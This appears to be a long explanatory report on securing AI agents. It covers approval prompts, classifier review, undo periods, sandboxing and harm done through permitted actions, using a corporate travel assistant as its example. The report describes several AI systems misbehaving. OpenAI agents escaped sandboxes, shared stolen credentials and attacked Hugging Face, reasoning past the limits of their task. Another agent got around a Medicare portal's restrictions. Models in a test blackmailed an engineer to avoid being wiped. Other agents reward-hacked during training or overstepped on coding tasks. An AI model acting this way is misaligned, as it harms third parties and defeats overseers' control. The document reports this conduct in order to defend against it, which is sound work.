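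The law is least settled on disputes between users and the companies that provide agents. Suppose an agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the traveller stated, but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The traveller could argue that a usable connection was an obvious condition, and the provider could answer that the traveller never stated it. Courts would have to decide such cases one by one, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

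According to a second commentary on Mondaq, from October 2026, the companies that can reconstruct events most precisely will do best in these disputes. For each trip, the travel company should keep the employee's form, the offer the assistant saw, the seller's terms, the policy check's decision and the payment record. AP2's signed mandates and receipts would add strong evidence of what the employee approved, but that evidence can also count against an employee who was misled. In the camera attack, the records would show that the user had agreed to pay up to $80.

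## Deciding which actions need approval, a delay or an undo

Spending caps limit what a bad purchase can cost. The company still has to decide which of the assistant's purchases and other actions a person should have a chance to stop. Asking about everything is less safe than it looks because it causes approval fatigue, where people who see many prompts start approving them without reading.

### Sorting actions into four groups

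The access inventory already records what each action could damage and whether someone can undo it. Three questions, asked in this order, are enough to sort the actions:

1. Does the assistant's job ever require this action? If not, **never allow** it. It's best to remove the tool or credential, and second best to write a rule that forbids the call.
2. Is the worst damage small, even if the assistant repeats the action up to its daily limit? If so, let it **run freely**.
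3. Can someone reverse the action, and will they notice a mistake in time? If so, let it **run with an undo period**.

For anything left over, the assistant has to **ask first**.

An undo period protects the company only if

time to notice + time to reverse < length of the undo period

A right to cancel until Friday is useless if the employee first looks at the booking on Sunday. Some harm can't be undone, such as leaking a passport number. The same tool can also belong in two groups, because the same call can book a refundable room or a non-refundable one. The gateway looks up the offer before it forwards the request, so it can tell the two apart.

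### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic's August 2026 study of 1,053 paid testers, mentioned earlier, measured how well people review an agent's requests. A research vendor hired the testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The study compared the testers' answers with those of the classifier, the model that reviews requests in auto mode.

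| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Together they stopped 943, so routine human review caught only six that the classifier missed. In the expected loss formula, q is 0.86 for the testers alone, 0.11 for the classifier alone and 0.10 for both.

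The testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of six. As their attention faded, the testers went from refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

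Anthropic ran this study and sells the product that did well in it. The testers weren't working on their own code, and someone whose own database was at risk might read more carefully before clicking "approve". The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the classifier to judge than most real cases.

Figures from ordinary use also support this, but less strongly. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That is weak evidence by itself, because most prompts are for safe commands and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. They may reject many of them because they want something different, not because they see a danger, but they evidently read the plans.

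### What a prompt costs

A prompt is worth showing if

p × h × L > t

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, h is the chance that the reviewer refuses a harmful action, L is the damage, and t is the cost of the reviewer's time. In an experiment described below, people spent about eight seconds on each prompt, which costs $0.13 at $60 an hour. If one booking in 1,000 is harmful, a wrong booking costs $600 and h is 13.6%, a prompt saves $0.08 on average. It costs more than it saves. For a $50,000 payment, the same prompt would save $6.80.

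Prompts for routine actions also make the prompts for high-stakes actions less effective. If a long run of routine prompts lowers h from 17% to 5%, the prompt for the $50,000 payment saves $2.50 instead of $8.50. An attacker could cause this on purpose. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attacks that wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

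Removing approval prompts without replacing them is dangerous, though. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran automated attacks on six coding agents. The attacks succeeded in 29.2% of trials with automatic approval off and in 95.6% with it on. There is a similar gap in how often agents do more than they were asked. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents harmless tasks with tempting ways to do too much, such as deleting the only copy of some passwords during a cleanup. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in a product that stops to ask before continuing, and in up to 27.7% in products that don't.

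US government officials disagree about how much human review is practical. MeriTalk (2026) reports that an adviser at Customs and Border Protection wants a person involved at all times, while a security lead at the Department of Agriculture doubts that agencies have enough staff to involve someone at every step.

### Approvals that people read

Most studies of approval involve programmers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, instead recruited 113 people who don't work in software and had them supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The day had 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the person had set, and seven went beyond them. Yan compared three arrangements:

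- The person approved or denied every action.
- A model let 8 actions through and asked the person about the other 10, including all seven that went too far.
- The person set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The table shows how often people approved some of the excessive actions when the assistant asked.

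| Action nobody had requested | Asked about everything | Model chose what to ask | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

People who set their own rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but having fewer prompts didn't make them more careful. They blocked only 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for people who approved each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then usually said yes. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never" for private information, although it would have blocked nothing the tasks required. People in all three groups felt equally in control.

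In the second arrangement, the model referred every excessive action to a person, and people approved 46% of them. A classifier that refers doubtful cases to a person may therefore let through many actions a company doesn't want. Some people probably wanted the action they approved, since a traveller may be glad of a call to the airport, and the day was a simulation with no real money at stake. Still, a company that already knows it doesn't want an action should forbid it rather than ask for approval.

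People refused far more often in Yan's experiment than in Anthropic's. The people and tasks were different, but Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved, and there were at most 18 of them. Approval prompts for programmers often show only a command. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of them the user had switched approvals off, and in 31 the prompt lacked the information the user needed to judge the action.

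Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They recommend that approval prompts make clear whether an action is reversible, and that users be able to reject a single action without rejecting the whole approach, or the reverse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that people not approve actions they benefit from, so an employee shouldn't approve their own upgrade to a hotel suite.

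### A classifier as the reviewer

Auto mode has been spreading as Claude Code's default since August, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. As Anthropic describes the early 2026 version, an action goes through up to four steps:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run without review. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
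2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them later.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services, goes to the classifier. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage objects, the same model considers the action again with step-by-step reasoning. If it still objects, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way.

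Anthropic hides the agent's explanations and the tool results from the classifier, which sees only the user's messages and the tool calls. So if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked that number up or made it up.

The second stage reduced wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, but it raised the share of real overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The test included only 52 such actions, so the true rate for the two stages together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the code's shared history.

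Anthropic later had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic also added actions that the classifier should refuse even if the user requests them, such as sending secrets outside the company. A model still has to recognise such an action, so this is weaker protection than not giving the agent the secret.

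### Independent tests of auto mode

Outside researchers got much worse results than Anthropic. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests with a clear purpose but an unclear scope, such as a request to clean up branches or restart services that doesn't say exactly which ones. The table compares the two results.

| Test | Harmful actions | Share that auto mode let through |
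|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions from real sessions, early 2026 | 52 | 17% |
| Unclear requests, April 2026 (Ji and colleagues) | 142 | 81% |
| Apollo's attacks, before and after the improvements | Not published | 12%, then 7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers, August 2026 | 1,053 | 11% |

Much of the 81% arose because the classifier never reviews edits to project files, and when the usual command wasn't available, the agent often got the same result by editing a file. Edits to project files made up more than a third of the agent's 253 changes. Even among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

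The requests were also deliberately hard, with permitted and forbidden targets close together. Ji and colleagues say their result reflects different work and doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the paper, adds that auto mode missed 94.4% of the harmful actions when the request concerned a single object and 77.6% when it was broadest. A small, precise action on the wrong target looks harmless. The test predates the improvements that followed Apollo's attacks, and nobody has published a repeat.

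A command such as "make clean" runs whatever instructions the project's files contain, so it can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. In a newer test, *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly destroys a file, each paired with a harmless task that uses exactly the same request and command. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the harmful tasks ended in damage, compared with 14.8% of a broader set of 682 tasks. These figures don't measure Anthropic's usual product, because both the agent and the classifier ran on other companies' models. But even a better model couldn't tell the harmful task from the harmless one if the classifier sees only text that is identical in both.

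Reported bypasses of agents' approval systems mostly follow one pattern, in which the agent reaches a forbidden result by a route that nobody checks.

A classifier like this is a trained model used as a permission. It makes statistical errors that an attacker can search for, as the agent does, and like any policy check it covers only the actions that pass through it. Its main advantage over the agent is that it never reads the hotel's email. That makes it a good replacement for routine approval prompts but a poor substitute for withholding a credential. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes the 11% it missed and prefers to run agents without access to anything that could do serious harm.

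### Undo periods

An undo period moves the human decision from before the action to after it, when the result is visible. The company can create one by delaying the action, as Railway now does with deleted volumes, or by letting the action happen and keeping a way to reverse it.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a system in which an agent's changes to files can be undone. It stores the changes in a separate layer and leaves the original files as they were. After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can return to an earlier state. At the end, the user reviews the changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes. Reading a secret can't be undone, so the user can require the system to ask before the agent opens certain files.

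They tested this on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. Claude Code detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it treated the damage as part of the task, as when a script copied a program to a new folder and then deleted the original. The user could still have reversed all three. On 112 routine file tasks, the system interrupted the user 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, with about the same number of tasks succeeding.

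How much safety an undo provides depends partly on who decides to use it. When Wu and colleagues ran YoloFS with a weaker model and left the agent to reverse its own mistakes, 35.3% of their tasks with hidden damage still ended badly. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, has a separate model review a report of what changed, and then keeps or discards the result. With Caper, 7.8% of those tasks ended badly, and only 1.0% of the matching harmless tasks were blocked. Without the report, the same reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the tasks, and no attacker tried to hide damage from the isolated copy. But the results suggest that reviewers do much better when they can see what an action did.

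An undo can't recall data that an agent has already sent out. On the broader set of tasks, YoloFS did no better than having no approval, partly because it couldn't take back a password once the agent had sent it. Zhong and colleagues also found that the user couldn't fully recover in 40% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks where the outcome was known. In the reports that showed whether users noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed it immediately, but people rarely report damage they never notice.

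For a reversible action, the two methods leave these average losses per mistake:

ask first: (1 − h) × L

undo period: (1 − u) × L + u × k

Here, u is the chance that someone notices and reverses the mistake in time, and k is the cost of reversing it. Suppose a wrong booking costs $600, employees notice 60% of wrong bookings before the deadline, and each cancellation takes $20 of staff time. With an undo period, the average loss per wrong booking is $252, compared with $518 for an approval prompt that people refuse 13.6% of the time. An attentive reviewer could make the prompt the better option, but only if the company keeps prompts rare.

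### The travel assistant's actions

| Action | Worst result within the existing limits | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Search hotels; read travel mail and calendar events | Wasted time | Run freely |
| Place a free hold, up to a fixed number | A few rooms briefly unavailable to others | Run freely |
| Book a refundable room that matches the form | The full price, if nobody cancels in time | Undo period, until the hotel's deadline |
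| Cancel the employee's own booking | No room, if the hotel then fills up | Undo period: the gateway waits an hour before sending the request |
| Book a non-refundable room | The full price | Ask the employee |
| Send passport details to the booked hotel | A permanent leak, if the hotel is fake | Ask the employee |
| Raise the price limit for a trip | Overspending on every such trip | Ask a manager |
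| Make a bank transfer; cancel a colleague's trip; change the assistant's own rules | Large or hard to reverse | Never allow |

After each booking, the company's software should send the employee a notice with the hotel, dates, price and cancellation deadline, and a link to cancel. If the deadline is less than a day away, the employee may not see the notice in time, so booking the refundable room should move to the "ask first" group. A cancellation that can't wait an hour should move there too.

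If 500 employees make the 2,000 requests each month and one request in ten needs approval, the average employee sees a prompt every two or three months. If the assistant asked before every tool call and each request took 10 calls, the average employee would see 40 prompts a month.

An approval for a non-refundable room might read: "Hotel Adler, Berlin, 8–10 December, $540. You can't get this money back after you approve. Your limit was $600." Ordinary software should fill in these details from the booking record, because a misled model could describe a bad purchase persuasively. The employee should be able to answer "not this hotel" or "only refundable rooms", so that the assistant doesn't offer another non-refundable room.

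After employees have approved every non-refundable booking for a few months, the company may want to let the agent make such bookings without approval. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. A better test is how many of the approved bookings employees later regretted or tried to cancel.

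## Isolating agents that run code and planning for isolation to fail

Sorting actions into groups works only if the company knows every action the assistant can take, which it no longer does once the assistant can write and run programs. Suppose the company adds a tool that runs code, to compare fares over hundreds of date combinations. That adds one entry to the tool list, but a program can open any file, contact any address and use any credential that its machine can reach. If a program found a working login for the booking service, it could book rooms directly, bypassing the gateway's rules.

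### What a sandbox has to limit

| What to limit | What a program could do without the limit | Strict setting | What the limit costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Read other employees' itineraries or change the assistant's own rules | One temporary folder with the files for this task | Someone has to copy files in and results out, and nothing carries over to the next task |
| Outgoing network traffic | Send data anywhere or fetch an attacker's instructions | No connections, or a short list of addresses | Programs can't download software or look anything up |
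| Credentials | Act in any account whose key it finds | None in the sandbox; the gateway adds them to approved requests | Programs that expect a key of their own need changes |
| Management interfaces | Create servers, open network routes or grant itself more access | No route to them from the sandbox | The agent can't set up or repair its own machines |

A management interface is the website or API through which an administrator creates, changes and deletes computers, networks and permissions. Access to it needs the strictest limit, because a program that reaches it may be able to remove the other three limits.

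Sandboxes also differ in strength. A container separates programs but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel but uses more memory and starts more slowly. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* warns that containers don't keep programs in, because flaws in the shared kernel let them escape.

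A less obvious drawback of limits is that they can make a task impossible, and a persistent agent may respond by attacking them. In May 2026, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive, but its sandbox had no internet access. The agent tried to get online by breaking into one of the few services it could reach. A company that tightens a sandbox should therefore also give the agent an easy way to stop and report what it lacks.

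### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Two months later, OpenAI agents broke out of their sandboxes and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. Two staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a Redwood Research researcher wrote the independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to review, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had also taken part in the attack, and METR warns that its analysis probably contains errors.

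The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to extract a secret string, called a flag, from a target program. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said all the models involved refused cybersecurity requests less often than normal. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

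OpenAI relied on these limits:

- Each agent ran in its own sandbox and wasn't supposed to have contact with the others.
- The sandboxes had no direct internet access, and network controls blocked outgoing connections.
- Agents could install software packages only from an internal service, which fetched copies from the public internet.

The package service was the weak point because every agent could reach it and it could reach the internet. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that "an allowed dependency became an Internet path."

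OpenAI had several warnings before the attack:

1. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the package service, and some used it to get online. An internal team saw some of this.
2. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the service to communicate and to probe the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
3. On 4 July, heavy use by agents crashed the service. Staff discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it. They rebuilt it, blocked the flaw and removed a credential that many agents had shared.
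4. On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. The next day, agents got online through the rebuilt service and set up a new message board.

Roughly 1,200 agents used the new board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent had found 14 working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed in a public dataset, and posted them for the others. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to a group of servers, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test.

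Hugging Face and OpenAI first concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. In a sample of 100 agents, however, METR found that around 60 mainly wanted to know how the scoring worked, while about 30 were mainly after solutions or other agents' records. The agents had already worked out how to calculate their flags, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's scorer didn't check transcripts for cheating, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

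Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion, and the company locked the agents out on 13 July. Many had stopped the day before, for reasons METR couldn't establish. Hugging Face then fixed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still didn't know whose agents they were.

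OpenAI found the answer after an alert on 19 July, when agents were breaking into its own research systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved elsewhere, and the two companies compared their findings. OpenAI blocked the test, cut off outgoing traffic from the sandboxes and later removed the package service from them. By 23 July it had shut down the research model's known workloads.

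### Why both safeguards failed

OpenAI's isolation had several layers, and some of them worked for a while. On 9 July, an agent broke out of its container into the virtual machine around it, but the network controls blocked its first attempt to reach the internet. It then got out through the package service. The same flawed service also let the agents communicate and share stolen credentials.

The chance that two boundaries both fail is

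P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

Suppose two boundaries each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 times. If half of the first boundary's failures also break the second, both fail once in 200 times, which is 50 times as often. OpenAI's report recommends several independent controls for each security goal, and its new design limits network access at the sandbox and, separately, around the whole group of machines.

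The number of agents also made isolation more likely to fail. If each of 20,000 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 86%. If the agents shared a message board, the others could then learn the route and use it too.

Training also failed to prevent the attack, although the agents often recognised that they were doing something nobody had authorised. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Training still had some effect. One agent refused to take part, another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset. But METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did, and it found no agent that tried to alert a person.

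OpenAI's training had encouraged some of this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time, but the site didn't let it set the time. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. Impossible tasks then gave the agents a reason to use what they had learned. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

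None of this is a fair test of the products OpenAI sells. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that giving the models the software and system prompt from Codex could cut their rate of breaking into out-of-scope systems by more than 99%. Codex's automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. These are OpenAI's results for its own product, but METR also thinks the missing classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions.

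The isolation could also have been stronger, since OpenAI resumed testing soon after agents had taken over a service that every sandbox used. Still, agents found flaws that nobody had known about, and a better sandbox may have unknown flaws too. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. The incident is strong evidence against relying on isolation or training alone, but we can infer little from it about how a well-trained agent would behave in a well-built sandbox.

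### What training adds once a boundary leaks

A more direct way to measure the effect of training is to leave a hole in a sandbox on purpose and count how often models with different training use it. OpenAI's experiments after the incident don't measure this effect, because they changed the software and system prompt around the models, not the training. As an invented example, if an older model used such a hole in 40% of runs and a better-trained one in 3%, p in the expected loss formula would fall to about a thirteenth for agents that encounter the hole.

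Such a test could overstate the improvement. If the better-trained model sometimes didn't exploit the hole because it suspected a test, it could exploit such holes more than 3% of the time in ordinary work.

Even a true rate of 3% wouldn't make it safe to leave a hole open. If ten agents encountered the hole and each independently had a 3% chance of using it, the chance that at least one would use it is 26%. With 100 agents, it is 95%. Good training gives the company more time to find the hole before an agent uses it.

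### The Medicare portal

A sandbox can't block the internet if the agent's task is to look things up online. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal test. The statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some of the information. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent got around the restrictions and accessed public and non-public files.

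Giving the agent narrower credentials wouldn't have prevented this. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI told the Australian government that the agent had needed no private account or password. Keeping it out therefore depended on the portal's own controls, which failed.

The portal's contents limited the damage. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, but that the portal holds no private or financial data about individuals. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity, and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach.

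### Planning for a boundary to fail

The company can plan for such failures by taking its boundaries one at a time. For each, it should assume that the boundary has failed, list everything an agent could then reach, and move the most valuable credentials somewhere else. For a travel assistant that runs code, the result might look like this:

| Boundary that fails | What lies behind it | What to change |
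|---|---|---|
| Wall of the sandbox | Everything on the host machine, including other employees' tasks | Run each task in its own virtual machine and delete the machine afterwards |
| Limit on outgoing traffic | Any address on the internet | Put only the current trip's data in the sandbox |
| Service that supplies software packages | Everything that service can reach, and every agent that uses it | Install the packages in advance and remove the connection |
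| Gateway | The booking login and the payment credentials | Run it on a separate machine, and have the card issuer enforce a daily limit too |

The gateway's row is the most worrying because the company can't remove the booking login without stopping the assistant's work. The company can still keep other credentials off that machine, such as those for payroll, backups and its cloud account. If a program in the sandbox needs a token, it should be short-lived and limited to the current trip.

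The attack on Hugging Face shows that the harm from a stolen credential depends on what it gives access to. One agent obtained a temporary credential for a single machine. The agent could read that machine's details, but Hugging Face's systems blocked it from listing other machines or opening stored secrets. Another agent took a token that could read the secret for a tool that managed access to groups of servers, which gave the agent an administrator's view of one group. Inside OpenAI, agents used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from one central store, including some for the security monitoring tool. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders to watch the credentials that let attackers turn initial access into a wider breach.

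After a breach, the company should replace every credential behind the failed boundary, including those that nobody saw the agent take. Earlier agents at OpenAI had left key material in a part of the package service that anyone could read, and on 19 July, agents in a separate test used it to regain administrator rights over the service.

Investigators also need tools that will work when an incident happens. Hugging Face tried to analyse its attack logs with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company had to use an open model on its own servers.

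Someone must also have the authority to stop the agents. OpenAI's staff had seen agents misusing the package service two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. The travel company could give its on-call staff a switch that disables the gateway's credentials and shuts down every sandbox. The switch would also stop legitimate bookings, so staff might hesitate to use it unless employees had another way to book, such as phoning a travel agent.

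## Handling harm done through permitted actions

The limits described so far block the travel assistant's access to things it doesn't need for its job. But it does need to book rooms, read travel mail and write to hotels, and it can do harm with any of these permissions. Least privilege can't prevent that harm, because removing a permission would also stop the useful work that depends on it.

### Harm that passes every check

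An employee asks the assistant to book a Berlin hotel for up to $600. It books a room at an approved chain for $580, although an equally good room nearer the meeting costs $550. The policy check allows the booking because the price is under $600. If 5% of the company's $1.2 million in monthly bookings goes on differences like this, the company loses $60,000 a month, far more than the $700 a month it expected to lose to fraud after replacing the company card with single-use card numbers. The assistant may have chosen badly, or a hotel's description may have steered it, as planted text did in the AP2 shopping experiment.

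A message can do damage even if every word is true. Maria Lopez has booked a hotel room in Berlin from 8 December and asks the assistant to tell the hotel that she'll come a day late. The assistant writes, "Ms Lopez will not be arriving on 8 December." The message goes to the right hotel and reveals nothing private, but the hotel reads it as a cancellation and sells the room. The gateway's one-hour delay on cancellations doesn't start because the assistant sent a message, not a cancellation request.

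Harmless steps can also add up to harm. For example, the assistant might book three directors on the same flight to a small town where only one company has its offices, then reserve a meeting room there in their employer's name. Each booking matches an approved form, but the hotel's staff can infer from them together that a takeover may be coming. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand payment. Listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine tasks for an administrator, but together they can make up a ransomware attack.

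### The blackmail experiments

In 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which models did serious harm with an ordinary office permission. The experiments placed models from many developers in fictional companies and gave them a goal and an unethical way to reach it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces some of the models' reasoning from one version. In that version, the model's goal was to serve American interests. Its task was to read the company's email and send suitable replies, and it had no other technical access. It learned from the emails that someone named Kyle was about to wipe it, with the chief executive's approval, and that Kyle was having an affair.

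Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe. One noted that this could be considered blackmail, then decided that its goal mattered more. Claude Opus 4 had the highest blackmail rate, 96%, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work.

Narrower permissions would hardly have helped, because the model needed to read mail and send replies, and the threat was a reply to a colleague, Kyle. Labels that track who may read each piece of data would probably also have let it through, since Kyle may read about his own affair. A rule requiring a person to approve every message would have stopped the threat if that person read the message.

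The 96% comes from a scenario the researchers built to elicit blackmail, so it doesn't estimate how often models blackmail people in real offices. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said the point was to give policymakers results vivid enough to make the risk feel real. But models have continued to misuse permitted actions in tests. In mid-2026, Anthropic presented four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers.

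### What reduced the misbehaviour

Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the models therefore fell back on what they had learned from general text, including science fiction about AI, and treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. A company that gives its assistant a different name should test it under that name.

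The researchers then gave Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Size of the training set | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 10 | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with responses that discuss ethics and values | 10 | 3% |
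| A larger set of those | 28 | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 1 | About zero |

The sizes are relative to the advice set, which was the smallest and did at least as well as any other. In its examples, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the model gives careful advice but has no action to take itself. Because this training looked so different from the tests, the improvement probably reflects more than learning to recognise them. Explaining the advice well was essential. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

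Training on examples that resembled the tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests but not on separate audits, which made the problem harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model on documents about its principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits still can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do catastrophic harm on its own.

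A more pessimistic assessment came from the same company, Anthropic, seven months later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the team that studies what happens inside models, says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems have recently attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

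Training on advice carried over to one set of tests and to a broader audit, but other training has often failed to carry over. A perfect score on a blackmail test is therefore weak evidence that the travel company's assistant will describe a late arrival clearly or choose hotels well.

### "The model is never the control"

Some security specialists conclude that a company shouldn't count on the model at all, writing that "the model is never the control." Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes their guidance, which is by Gee Rittenhouse, who oversees security services at AWS; three AWS specialists; and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff.

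Their main example is an agent whose system prompt tells it to show each user only the records that user may see. Anyone who persuades the agent to ignore this rule can see the other records. They would instead have the company's existing access system filter the records, so that the model never receives any the user may not see. They consider denying tool calls by default the most important safeguard, because it still works when the model misbehaves or an attacker has planted instructions. AWS has a commercial interest here because it sells software for this, but the argument is sound.

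The slogan applies less well to permitted actions. In the expected loss formula, it sets p to 1, which means assuming that the model will attempt every harmful action and relying on limits to block the attempt or reduce the damage. That assumption is right for the finance login, because the company can delete the login. The rules allow hotel bookings, however, so q is close to 1 for them. If p were also 1, every booking would be as bad as the rules permit, and nobody would use such an assistant. A company that deploys one is therefore relying on the model to choose reasonably well.

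The guidance refers high-impact actions to a person but lets low-impact ones run unattended when confidence in them is high, so harmful mistakes can still happen without review. For these, it recommends permanent logs, backups that the agent can't reach, and automatic cut-offs that suspend an agent when it crosses a threshold. These measures can stop a harm from spreading or recurring. But a cut-off depends on something measurable, and a misleading message to a hotel doesn't cross any obvious threshold.

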